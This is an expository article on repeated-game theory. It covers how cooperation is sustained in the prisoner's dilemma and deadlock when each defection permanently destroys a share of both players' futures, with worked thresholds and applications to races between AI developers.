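# Cooperation in repeated games when defection permanently destroys part of the future

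## The prisoner's dilemma, deadlock and repeated play

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round, and each sees what the other did after every round. Economists and political scientists use such games to explain how firms or states can keep an agreement that nobody enforces. Whoever breaks the agreement gains for a round and then loses the other side's cooperation. This explanation assumes that breaking the agreement leaves the later rounds intact, which is not true of some agreements. If two rivals have agreed to hold back a dangerous technology and one of them goes ahead with it, the result may permanently damage or end both their futures.

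Whether that danger helps cooperation depends on which game the rivals are playing, and the two that matter most here are the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual restraint to an open contest, but each does better by defecting. In deadlock, both prefer an open contest to mutual restraint.

### Four games with two moves

Each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. Four letters stand for what a player gets in the round: R (for "reward") if both cooperate, T ("temptation") for defecting alone, S ("sucker") for cooperating alone, and P ("punishment") if both defect. A prisoner's dilemma is any such game with T > R > P > S. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 it looks like this, the row player's payoff first:

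| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor separates two suspects and offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve a moderate sentence, and if both stay silent, both serve a light one. Silence is cooperation and confession is defection. In the table, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection therefore *dominates* cooperation, meaning it is better whatever the other player does. So two players who each reason correctly get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing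 only their own move.

In a single round, the players' strategic situation depends mostly on the order of the four payoffs. Starting from the prisoner's dilemma, swapping R and P in that order gives deadlock, swapping T and R gives the stag hunt, and swapping P and S gives chicken. All four games can use the same four numbers, assigned to different outcomes.

| Game | Order | Both cooperate | One defects (defector's payoff first) | Both defect | Equilibrium in a single round |
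|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | Both defect |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 5, 5 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 3, 3 | 5, 1 | 0, 0 | One defects and the other cooperates |

Deadlock looks like the prisoner's dilemma from outside because both players defect in both games, but in deadlock both prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, a study of how states cooperate with no authority above them, gave the example of the United States and the Soviet Union. If both prefer an arms race to arms control, conflict is inevitable, and diplomacy cannot prevent it because there is no mutual gain to be found. Oye passed on a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that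 analysts who observe a conflict should first suspect deadlock, before asking why the two parties failed to realise a common interest. Oye wrote that game theorists had largely ignored deadlock because its outcome follows so directly from its payoffs.

The stag hunt is a problem of trust. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can chase a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt stag if the other does, and to chase a hare otherwise. If a hunter has no idea what his partner will do, his best choice depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) uses a version in which a shared stag is worth 4, a hare 3, and waiting alone for the stag 0. If the partner is equally likely to do either, the stag is worth 2 on average and the hare 3, so a cautious hunter takes the hare. With the numbers in the table above, the same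 calculation favours the stag, by 2.5 to 2.

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other. Swerving is cooperation and holding course is defection. Each driver would like the other to swerve, but a collision is the worst outcome for both, so a driver who expects the other to hold course should swerve. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other holds course, and the payoffs don't determine which driver swerves. In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. With the table's numbers, each then defects with probability 2/3, so they collide with probability 4/9.

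### Why a known last round undoes cooperation

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. Repetition may give players a reason to cooperate, since a player who defects in one round can expect retaliation in the next.

When the players know that the game will last exactly a hundred rounds, however, the standard argument leaves defection in every round as the only possible outcome. In round 100 there is no later round in which to punish or reward anyone, so the players face an ordinary one-round dilemma and both defect. In round 99 they know that both will defect in round 100 whatever they do now, so cooperating cannot improve the next round, and both defect again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to round 98 and every earlier round.

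The argument uses a stricter idea of equilibrium than the one above. In a repeated game, a strategy is a complete plan that gives a move for every possible history, including histories that never occur. A pair of plans can be a Nash equilibrium even if it contains threats that nobody would carry out, because the Nash condition tests the plans only along the path that play actually takes. An equilibrium is *subgame-perfect* if the plans remain best replies to each other after every history, so that players would be willing to carry out their threats.

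Cooperation between real people does not unravel like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, players in long games with a fixed end behave much like players in games without one, except in the last few rounds. One explanation, from David Kreps and colleagues in 1982, is that a player who thinks the other may simply be copying their previous move can rationally cooperate until near the end. Another possibility is that people follow rules and cannot make an exception for the final round. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) models this by giving each player a single probability of sticking to the rule "cooperate until someone defects" at every point in the game. Lowering that probability for the last round lowers it for all the earlier ones too. A player therefore cannot choose to defect only in the last round, which is what starts the unravelling,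 and full cooperation can survive if the game is long enough.

The strict argument against cooperation can hold even when the players do not know exactly which round is last. It is enough that both know an upper limit on the number of rounds, or a schedule on which the chance of another round shrinks and stays small. They can then work out the round at which the future stops outweighing the gain from defecting, and cooperation unravels backwards from that round.

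### The discount factor and grim trigger

The usual remedy is to let the game go on indefinitely, with the future always looming equally large. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one. A payoff of 3 in the next round counts as 3δ today, a payoff of 3 in the round after that as 3δ², and so on. A constant payoff of R in every round, starting now, is worth

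$$R + \delta R + \delta^2 R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-\delta}.$$

The discount factor δ can measure impatience, as an interest rate does, or the probability that there is a next round. On the second reading, if δ = 0.9, each round has a one in ten chance of being the last, and the game lasts ten rounds on average. The arithmetic is the same either way, and where both apply, the two factors multiply. A player who values the next round at 95 per cent of this one, and gives it a 90 per cent chance of happening, has a δ of 0.855. Under the second reading, the ordinary model already allows the game to end, but the players cannot influence when it does, so it is as likely to end after a thousand rounds of cooperation as after a thousand rounds of defection.

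Now suppose that both players use *grim trigger*: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect forever. John Nash described this strategy in a few sentences of comment on a draft of Flood's report, together with both readings of the discount factor. To see when it holds, compare what a player gets from keeping to it with what he gets from defecting now. Keeping to it gives R in every round. Defecting gives T once. From the next round on, the other player defects forever, and the best reply to that is to defect as well, which gives P in every later round. So cooperation holds if

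$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and collecting the terms in δ gives

$$\delta \;\geq\; \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At that value a player is indifferent, since cooperation is worth 3/0.5 = 6 and defection is worth 5 + 1 = 6. Cooperation is better at δ = 0.9, where it is worth 30 and defection 14, but worse at δ = 0.4, where it is worth 5 and defection about 5.7. A defector gains T − R = 2 once and loses R − P = 2 in every later round, so cooperation is at least as good as defection only if the player values all the later rounds together at least as much as the current one.

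Grim trigger also passes the stricter test. After a defection, each player expects the other to defect forever. Nothing he does will change that, and defecting is the better move in every round, so he would carry out the threat.

No strategy can sustain cooperation in every round at a lower δ than grim trigger can. A player who always defects gets at least P each round, so no punishment is harsher than P forever, which grim trigger already imposes. *Refundable Deposits* (2026), a paper on restoring cooperation in games with a fixed end, gives the same threshold in rescaled payoffs. Mutual defection is worth 0, lone defection 1 and mutual cooperation r, which lies between them. Cooperation requires r ≥ 1 − δ, and if r is lower, it fails even over an infinite horizon. In the example above, r is 0.5, so the threshold for δ is again 0.5.

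### The folk theorem, and why it does not help in deadlock

Grim trigger is one of many strategies, and patient players can sustain many outcomes besides steady cooperation. The folk theorem describes which outcomes they can sustain. It circulated among game theorists in the 1950s before anyone published it. Stating the theorem requires first defining the payoff a player can guarantee himself.

A player's *reservation value* is the lowest payoff the other player can hold him to when he responds as well as he can. No equilibrium of the one-shot or repeated game can give him a lower average payoff, because he could always deviate and secure his reservation value. The folk theorem is nearly the converse. It says that any pair of average payoffs that the players could reach by some mixture of the four outcomes, and that gives each of them more than his reservation value, is the result of some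 equilibrium if both players are patient enough. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves that for two players this holds even when the equilibrium must be subgame-perfect.

In the prisoner's dilemma the reservation value is P, because a player can hold the other to P by defecting but cannot push the other's payoff any lower. Mutual cooperation gives each player R, which is more than P, so sufficiently patient players can sustain it. They can also sustain cooperation in half the rounds, or in a tenth of them, and permanent defection is an equilibrium at every δ. The folk theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible but does not predict that it will occur. The same limitation applies to every threshold of this kind.

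An agreement to cooperate cannot be sustained in deadlock because each player's reservation value, P, is greater than R. A player who defects in every round gets T when the other cooperates and P when the other defects, so he never gets less than P. With the payoffs in the table, he can secure 3 a round by defecting, while the agreement offers him 1. At δ = 0.9, the discounted totals are 30 and 10, and the gap widens as the players become more patient. The threat of permanent mutual defection cannot sustain the agreement, because both players prefer that outcome to cooperating. Under the grim-trigger formula, cooperation would require a discount factor of at least (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 1)/(5 − 3) = 2, but discount factors are below 1.

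Repetition is useless in deadlock, with one exception that does not involve mutual cooperation. If T is large enough, the players may do better by taking turns, each defecting alone in every other round. Each player's average payoff is then (T + S)/2, which exceeds P if, for example, T is 8 and the other payoffs are unchanged. With T at 5, the average is 2.5, and steady mutual defection is still better.

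### When defection can destroy the future

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys all or most of the value the future could have held. Extinction is the clearest example, but a civilisation could also survive with its prospects permanently lost. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which applies game theory to labour markets and AI governance, identifies extinction and permanent disempowerment as the dangers of a hasty race to advanced AI, and argues that the winner would face them along with everyone else. If so, the payoffs of such a race depend on these dangers as well as the prize.

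A shared danger can change which game the players are in. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers two parties who each decide whether to start a process in which AI systems design ever better successors. Each party that starts it gains 1 but causes an expected damage of r to both, so the damage doubles if both start it. Holding back is cooperation here, so T is 1 − r, R is 0, P is 1 − 2r and S is −r. At r = 1/4 the game is deadlock, and both parties are content to go ahead. At r = 3/4 it is a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes at r = 1/2, where both parties get the same payoff from going ahead together as from holding back together. Above r = 1, neither party would start the process even if the other held back.

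The same shift can happen over a whole game whose single rounds are deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) sets T at 2.4, P at 2, R at 1 and S at 0.6, with unsafe development as the defecting move. Two players who are always unsafe can expect 68 points each over the race, against 59 for two who are always safe. But unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything at the end. Once that risk passes about 13 per cent, the expected score for two unsafe players falls below 59, so both would do better if both played safe.

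The prisoner's dilemma shows that wanting cooperation is not enough to sustain it. Damage that occurs once, within a round or at the end of a race, also doesn't capture the effect of permanently losing a share of the remaining future with each defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, this loss falls partly on the defector, which should discourage him, but it also shrinks the future in which the other player could punish him. In deadlock, the guarantee of P in every round depended on defection leaving the future intact. How large must the loss be for cooperation to last in either game, and how large for it to last without a threat of punishment?

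## How a permanent loss changes the value of the future

*Evolutionary games on graphs* defines the ordinary repeated game as one in which the available moves and payoffs are the same in every round, regardless of what the players have done before. Suppose instead that defection permanently reduces later payoffs. A round with one defector multiplies all later payoffs, for both players, by 1 − x, and a round with two defectors multiplies them by 1 − y. Mutual cooperation leaves them unchanged. These losses accumulate, but a defection does not reduce payoffs in its own round.

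For example, if x is 0.1 and mutual cooperation initially gives each player 3 per round, it gives 2.7 after one lone defection and 2.43 after two.

### The value of cooperating and of defecting forever

Steady cooperation never sets off a loss, so its value is the same as before, R/(1 − δ). Permanent mutual defection pays P in the current round, then (1 − y)P, then (1 − y)²P, and the players discount each of these payments as usual. Its value, W, is therefore

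$$W = P + \delta(1-y)P + \delta^2(1-y)^2P + \dots = \frac{P}{1-\delta(1-y)}.$$

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor δ of 0.9, continued mutual cooperation is worth 30. Continued mutual defection is worth 10 if it destroys none of the future, 5.3 if each round destroys a tenth of what remains (y = 0.1), and 1 if the first round destroys all of it (y = 1).

The formula for W is the ordinary one with δ(1 − y) in place of δ. Mutual defectors therefore value the future as less patient players would, while cooperators keep their full δ, so patience matters more than it does without a loss. At a δ of 0.99, mutual defection is worth 100 without a loss and 9.2 with a y of 0.1. W stays below P/y, which is 10 in this example, however close δ comes to 1, while the value of cooperation grows without limit.

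A player who defects alone gets T immediately and then a fraction 1 − x of what would otherwise have followed. His total is T + δ(1 − x)V, where V is the value the later play would have in an undamaged game. If both players defect forever afterwards, V is W. If he keeps defecting while the other player keeps cooperating, his total is T/(1 − δ(1 − x)).

A permanent loss shrinks all later payoffs by the same factor, so a move that was the best reply before the loss is still the best reply after it. Players therefore have no reason to become more careful or more reckless as losses accumulate. That would no longer be true if they had fixed costs that did not shrink along with the payoffs.

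Economists have studied other repeated games in which the weight of the future depends on play. In Kochov and Song's *Repeated Games with Endogenous Discounting*, players' preferences make them more or less patient depending on what happens in the game. In the share-loss model, their patience stays fixed, but defection permanently destroys part of the future.

### When both players defect at once

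How x and y are related depends on the source of the danger. If each defection does its damage independently, each leaves a fraction 1 − x of the future and the two together leave (1 − x)², so

$$y = 1-(1-x)^2 = 2x - x^2.$$

Then x = 0.1 gives y = 0.19. At the other extreme, the losses do not accumulate, so y = x.

The two cases differ in the added risk, y − x, which is the extra loss a player causes by defecting when the other is defecting anyway. It is zero if y = x. For independent losses it is x(1 − x), which peaks at 0.25 when x is 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when x is 0.9. So even with independent losses, a player adds little to the damage by defecting when the other player's defection is already destroying nearly everything.

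Conitzer also analysed a version of his game of self-improving AI in which the damage does not double when both parties go ahead, and thought that the right model was probably somewhere between the two versions. His reason for not doubling the damage is that self-improvement may either always end humanity or never do so, without anyone knowing which, so two attempts would be no more dangerous than one. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on rivals who could each build a superintelligence, also arrives at y = x, but for a different reason. Its author assumes that the first such system could defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's system can cause a disaster. In reply to a reader, the author accepted that the analysis changes if a loser's system could cause one too.

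Conitzer's reason does not fit a game with many rounds. If the process either always ends humanity or never does, surviving it once proves it harmless, and later rounds carry no risk. But the formula for W includes a new loss in every round. Combining it with y = x requires assuming that every round brings a new danger common to both players, such as a new generation of a technology that either might release.

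The joint loss could also be larger than independence implies, for instance if rivals cut corners because they are racing each other. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models how technological progress affects the chance of human extinction. The model allows technologies to be either more or less dangerous together than one at a time.

### A certain loss and a chance of extinction

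The letter x can stand for either the share of the future that a defection is certain to destroy or the probability that a defection destroys all of it. If the future is worth V, a defection leaves (1 − x)V, with certainty in the first case and on average in the second. After n lone defections, a fraction (1 − x)ⁿ of the future remains in the first case, and the whole future remains with probability (1 − x)ⁿ in the second. The same formulas apply to both cases for a risk-neutral player, who cares only about the average. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms developing a dangerous technology, uses the same device in continuous time, weighting the profit at each moment by the probability that no disaster has happened yet.

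The equivalence fails if the payoffs are amounts of money or goods and a player values each extra unit less than the one before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a standard utility function with this property. With the curvature they choose in their simulation, consuming C gives a utility of 2(1 − 1/√C), on a scale where consuming 1 is no better than being dead.

| Consumption | Utility now | Utility after losing half of consumption | Average utility with a 50 per cent chance of extinction |
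|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.72 | 0.9 |

Someone near subsistence is better off taking the gamble, because losing half of everything is as bad as death, but for someone rich, losing half hardly matters and the gamble is terrible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner draw the same contrast with earlier work on catastrophes that cut consumption by a fixed proportion. In that work, rich and poor societies would give up the same fraction of their consumption to avoid the cut, whereas a richer society will give up more for safety when the catastrophe is extinction. So if we read the payoffs as money, a wealthy player may fear a chance x of extinction far more than the share-loss formulas imply.

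A player may also care how risk is spread over time, as in the repeated games studied in Kochov and Song's *Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility* (2023). With a risk of extinction, either all the later rounds take place or none does. If each later round instead had an independent chance of yielding nothing, the expected total payoff could be the same, but good rounds would make up for bad ones. A player who wants that kind of hedge would mind extinction more than one who doesn't.

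Players who do not know x can measure the damage from a certain loss, but a gamble that they survive leaves no damage to measure. After a run of luck, they may conclude that defection is safer than it is.

### Zero means no future

In an ordinary repeated game, adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change the players' incentives. The threshold (T − R)/(T − P) contains only differences between payoffs, so the added amount cancels. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) uses this to describe any prisoner's dilemma with two numbers, the gain from defecting against a cooperator and the loss from cooperating against a defector. The usual method is to subtract P from every payoff and divide by R − P, so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation is worth 1.

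With a permanent loss, subtracting P from every payoff is no longer harmless, because a lost future is always worth zero. Setting P to zero would then imply that endless mutual defection is no better than extinction. Multiplying all the payoffs by a positive number still doesn't change the players' incentives.

If δ is 0.4, x and y are both 0.1, and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating forever is worth 5, while defecting, followed by mutual defection forever, is worth 5.56. Adding 10 to every payoff makes cooperating worth 21.7 and defecting worth 21.2, so cooperating becomes the better choice. Without the permanent loss, defecting would be better by 0.67 in both versions. The immediate gain from defecting is 2 in both, but a tenth of the future is worth more when every round is worth 10 more.

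Destroying the future therefore deters defection only if the players have something to lose. Subtracting 4 from the original payoffs gives 1, −1, −3 and −4, which is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a player with a δ of 0.9 values endless cooperation at −10. If defecting ends the game for good, he gets 1 instead, so the destruction gives him a reason to defect. If R is zero, he loses nothing when the cooperative future disappears, so its destruction cannot deter him. If R is positive and P is negative, the destruction makes mutual defection less bad by cutting it short. With a P of −1 and a δ of 0.9, mutual defection is worth −10 if it destroys nothing and −5.3 if y is 0.1.

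Authors assign zero utility to different outcomes, so their numbers need converting before comparison. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assign it to death. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the status quo is zero, winning the race is positive and doom is negative. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the rival holds back, a player breaks even on building when the chance of doom is 10 per cent. Moving the zero to doom makes the status quo worth 9 and winning worth 10. A 10 per cent chance of losing 10 then cancels the gain of 1 from winning.

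A reader of the essay objected that a superintelligence may determine whether the individuals making the decision die of old age or live more or less forever. Someone who thinks this way expects only a short future if he shows restraint, so he loses less by destroying that future than his country or company would.

Players can still earn something after a relationship ends. In *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, Khodarinova and Webb let players leave each other and collect a fixed payoff in every later round. They found that this option can help cooperation when the payoff is neither too high nor too low. If it is higher than R, even cooperating partners would rather leave, and if it is lower than P, nobody would leave to escape a defector.

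### Background risk

Some games can end regardless of what the players do, as in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013), where every round has the same chance of being the last. If that chance is h, the discount factor falls from δ to δ(1 − h) for cooperators and defectors alike. Mutual cooperation is then worth R/(1 − δ(1 − h)), and mutual defection is worth P/(1 − δ(1 − h)(1 − y)).

Background risk weakens cooperation because it reduces the value of the future that a defector risks losing without reducing his immediate gain. When δ is 0.9 and h is 0.5, the effective discount factor falls to 0.45, below the minimum of 0.5 that grim trigger needs in the standard example without a permanent loss.

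A 10 per cent risk of losing the future in each round can widen or narrow the gap in value between cooperation and mutual defection, depending on whether the players cause it. With the standard payoffs and a δ of 0.9, the gap is 20 when there is no risk. If mutual defection creates the risk and cooperation is safe, cooperation is worth 30 and mutual defection 5.3, so the gap grows to 24.7. If the risk is present whatever the players do, mutual defection is still worth 5.3 but cooperation is worth only 15.8, and the gap shrinks to 10.5.

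For humanity as a whole, natural background risk appears to be tiny. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the probability of extinction from natural catastrophes is below one in 870,000 a year. In their simulation, they set the present risk from human activity at about 0.1 per cent a year, at least 870 times as high. For two players, however, most of that human risk may also be background risk. If a third developer races ahead whatever the other two agree, the danger it creates is part of their background risk, h, and makes their agreement harder to sustain. If the third developer joined the agreement, restraint could prevent that danger.

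### Danger that outlasts a defection

In the share-loss model, a round is risky only if somebody defects in it, so the risk ends as soon as all players stop defecting. Some dangers last longer than the actions that create them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish *transition risk*, which comes from developing a technology, from *state risk*, which comes from having it. A single experiment that might go wrong poses a transition risk, while a world full of easily engineered pathogens faces state risk for as long as it stays that way.

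Fudenberg and Koh include state risk in their model of a race between firms. The probability of disaster depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. If both firms pause while they are above the threshold, the danger continues until the threshold reaches the leading firm's capability.

A lasting risk can reduce the value of the future much more than a one-time risk. Suppose that R is 3, δ is 0.9 and x is 0.1, and that one player defects once, after which both cooperate forever. If the risk passes with the defection, the future from the next round on is worth 27, compared with 30 if nobody had defected. If the defection creates a risk of 0.1 in every round from then on, the future is worth 14.2. If safety work eventually removes the risk, the value lies between the two. A lasting risk is therefore a stronger deterrent before the first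 defection. Afterwards, neither player can remove it by cooperating, and it weakens any cooperation they try to rebuild.

State risk also makes it doubtful that holding back is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that if the present state of technology is dangerous, a society that stays in it forever will eventually suffer a catastrophe. Faster progress shortens the exposure. In their simulation, which assumes well-chosen safety policy, a sudden leap of ten years raises the probability of long-run survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 per cent. With transition risk, stopping can avoid the dangerous experiments altogether. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, running the same experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged.

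Their case for speed applies when protective technologies accelerate along with dangerous ones. They also give an example in which only the dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve on their own schedule, and the chance of long-run survival falls from some positive number to zero. A race between rivals looks more like this example, at least where each gains by advancing capability and leaves safety to others. It is therefore reasonable to treat cooperation as the safe move, provided that h includes any risk in the present state.

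### Who bears the loss

In the model so far, a defection by either player destroys part of both players' futures. Conitzer makes the same assumption, as do Fudenberg and Koh, and it suits a catastrophe that nobody escapes. Other losses fall only on the defector or only on the victim. The table shows how much more of his own future a player loses by defecting than by cooperating, as a share of the future he had at the start of the round. The row for the defector assumes that each player's loss depends only on his own move.

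| Who bears the loss | If the other player cooperates | If the other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | x | y − x |
| The defector only | x | x |
| The victim only | 0 | 0 |

A shared loss and a private one deter defection equally when the other player cooperates, but they may not when the other player defects. A player who defects and bears the loss privately loses x whatever the other does, whereas cooperating against a defector when the loss is shared saves only y − x, which may be zero.

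A loss that falls on the victim alone deters defection only if the victim retaliates. With the standard payoffs, a δ of 0.9 and an x of 0.1, a player who defects forever against someone who never retaliates gets 26.3 if he bears the loss himself, which is less than the 30 he would get from mutual cooperation. If only the victim bears the loss, he gets 50. If the victim retaliates forever, each player then inflicts losses on the other, and the original defector gets 9.7, compared with 14 in a game without losses.

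This calculation assumes that the defector can keep exploiting a victim whose own future is shrinking. If the victim dies or leaves, the defector has to live on what he can get alone. In *High Cost of Survival Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* (2025), players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma must spend resources to stay alive, so being exploited can be fatal, and a high cost of survival favours cooperation.

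Race experiments have often used a private loss. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the accumulated risk falls only on the company that took it. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares people with language models in a similar race, every company that develops unsafely accumulates risk, but only the winner, or tied winners, can suffer the setback. A company that finishes behind gets no share of the prize but keeps its earnings from the rounds, however unsafe it was, so the risk gives a company that expects to lose no reason to be careful.

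In an actual catastrophe, much of the loss would fall on people who are not players. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster matters to the two firms only because it ends their profits, and they note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also considered society's losses. If a firm ignores those losses, R measures only the profits it expects from holding back.

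## The prisoner's dilemma with a permanent loss

A player who breaks off mutual cooperation gains T − R in that round but destroys a share x of both players' futures. He may lose more if the other player then stops cooperating. Cooperation is stable if these two losses together are at least as large as the gain. If x is large enough, the first loss is sufficient by itself.

### Cooperation backed by grim trigger

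Suppose that both players use grim trigger. Keeping to it is worth R/(1 − δ), as in the ordinary game, while a defector gets T now and, from the next round on, a share 1 − x of W, the value of permanent mutual defection. Cooperation is therefore stable if

$$T + \delta(1-x)W \;\leq\; \frac{R}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{where } W = \frac{P}{1-\delta(1-y)}.$$

If x and y are zero, this is the ordinary condition, and the minimum δ is (T − R)/(T − P). If a single defection destroys the entire future, the defector gets only T, so the minimum is (T − R)/T. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the minimum falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Below 0.4, cooperation fails even if defection is certain to end the game, because a player that impatient prefers 5 now to 3 in every round.

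Economists call this minimum the critical discount factor, and *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* refers to theoretical work that uses changes in this factor to predict cooperation. Small losses don't change it much. If x is 0.1 and the losses are independent, the factor falls from 0.5 to about 0.47.

The condition assumes that both players would keep defecting after a defection, as they would in the ordinary game. With a permanent loss, mutual defection need not be an equilibrium, although it always is when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the losses are independent.

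### Cooperation without punishment

Now suppose that the other player will cooperate in every round, whatever happens. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperation gets T, followed by a share 1 − x of the cooperative future. Defecting doesn't pay if

$$T + \frac{\delta(1-x)R}{1-\delta} \;\leq\; \frac{R}{1-\delta},$$

which simplifies to

$$x \;\geq\; \frac{(1-\delta)(T-R)}{\delta R}.$$

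Cooperation from the next round onward has a present value of δR/(1 − δ). The threshold is the gain from defecting, T − R, divided by that value. If R is 3 and δ is 0.9, the present value is 27, so a player who gains 2 by defecting breaks even if defection destroys 2/27 of it, or about 7.4%.

The threshold is the same whether a player plans to defect once or forever, because after a defection he faces the same choice with all the payoffs scaled down. If the first defection doesn't raise his total payoff, neither does the second. Above the threshold, cooperating in every round is the best reply to a player who would never retaliate.

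If δ is written as 1/(1 + r), where r is an interest rate per round, the threshold is r(T − R)/R. A δ of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of about 11 per cent. Defecting against a cooperator raises the round's payoff by two thirds, from 3 to 5, so the threshold is two thirds of the interest rate, or 7.4 per cent. For very patient players, even a small risk is enough, since the threshold at a δ of 0.99 is 0.7 per cent.

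Two players who cooperate unconditionally are then in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, since the comparison is the same after every history. They don't need to threaten each other or notice each other's defections, which helps if defection is hard to detect. They can also recover from a mistake. Suppose δ is 0.9, x is 0.1, losses are independent, and one player defects by accident. If both carry on cooperating, the rest of the game is worth 27 at the start of the next round, compared with 3.3 under grim trigger.

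Like the threshold for ordinary grim trigger, this one doesn't guarantee cooperation, because players who expect each other to defect may both defect.

### The two thresholds compared

The table gives the smallest loss share that makes cooperation stable with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and independent losses.

| Discount factor δ | With grim trigger | Without punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.007 |
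| 0.9 | 0 | 0.074 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

At a δ of 0.9, grim trigger works without any loss, and a loss share of 0.074 makes punishment unnecessary. At a δ of 0.45, ordinary grim trigger fails. Cooperating is worth 3/0.55 = 5.45, while defecting is worth 5 now and 0.82 from the later rounds of mutual defection, or 5.82 in total. A loss share of 0.25 cuts the value of those later rounds to 0.45, which makes cooperation marginally better. Without punishment, the loss share would have to be about 0.81 to deter defection.

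The grim-trigger threshold also depends on how the damage from two defections combines. If two defections do no more damage than one, so that y = x, the threshold at δ = 0.45 is 0.31 instead of 0.25. Mutual defection destroys less in that case, so it is a milder punishment. The threshold without punishment doesn't depend on y, because the players never defect at the same time.

When δ is 0.9, adding 2 to every payoff reduces the threshold without punishment by two fifths, because the future becomes more valuable while the gain from defecting stays at 2. A background risk of 0.1 per round has the opposite effect because it lowers the effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.81.

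| Case | Gain from defecting | Value of the cooperative future | Smallest x without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 27 | 0.074 |
| Payoffs 7, 5, 3, 2 | 2 | 45 | 0.044 |
| Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 and a background risk of 0.1 | 2 | 12.8 | 0.156 |

So a background risk of 10 per cent more than doubles the risk that defection must carry before cooperation is worthwhile without the threat of punishment. The size of the payoffs matters even more for the impatient players with a δ of 0.45. Adding 2 to every payoff lowers their threshold from 0.25 to 0.06 under grim trigger, and from 0.81 to 0.49 without punishment.

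### How the loss replaces punishment

The loss deters a defector by itself, but it also leaves less of a future in which to punish him. To see which effect is larger, write F for the value of the cooperative future, δR/(1 − δ). The grim-trigger condition then becomes

$$T - R \;\leq\; xF + (1-x)(F - \delta W).$$

The first term on the right is the loss from the destroyed part of the future. The second is the loss from punishment, which is the difference between the payoffs from cooperation and mutual defection in the part that remains. At δ = 0.45, F is 2.45, and the two losses change with x as follows.

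| Loss share x | Cost of the loss | Cost of the punishment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.57 | 1.82 |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
| 0.82 | 2.01 | 0.36 | 2.37 |
| 1 | 2.45 | 0 | 2.45 |

The loss and the punishment together have to reach 2, the gain from defecting. Their total is F − δ(1 − x)W, where δ(1 − x)W is everything the defector can still expect after the current round. Punishment becomes weaker as x rises, but the larger loss more than makes up for it. If P is positive, a larger loss always reduces what the defector can expect and so makes defection less attractive.

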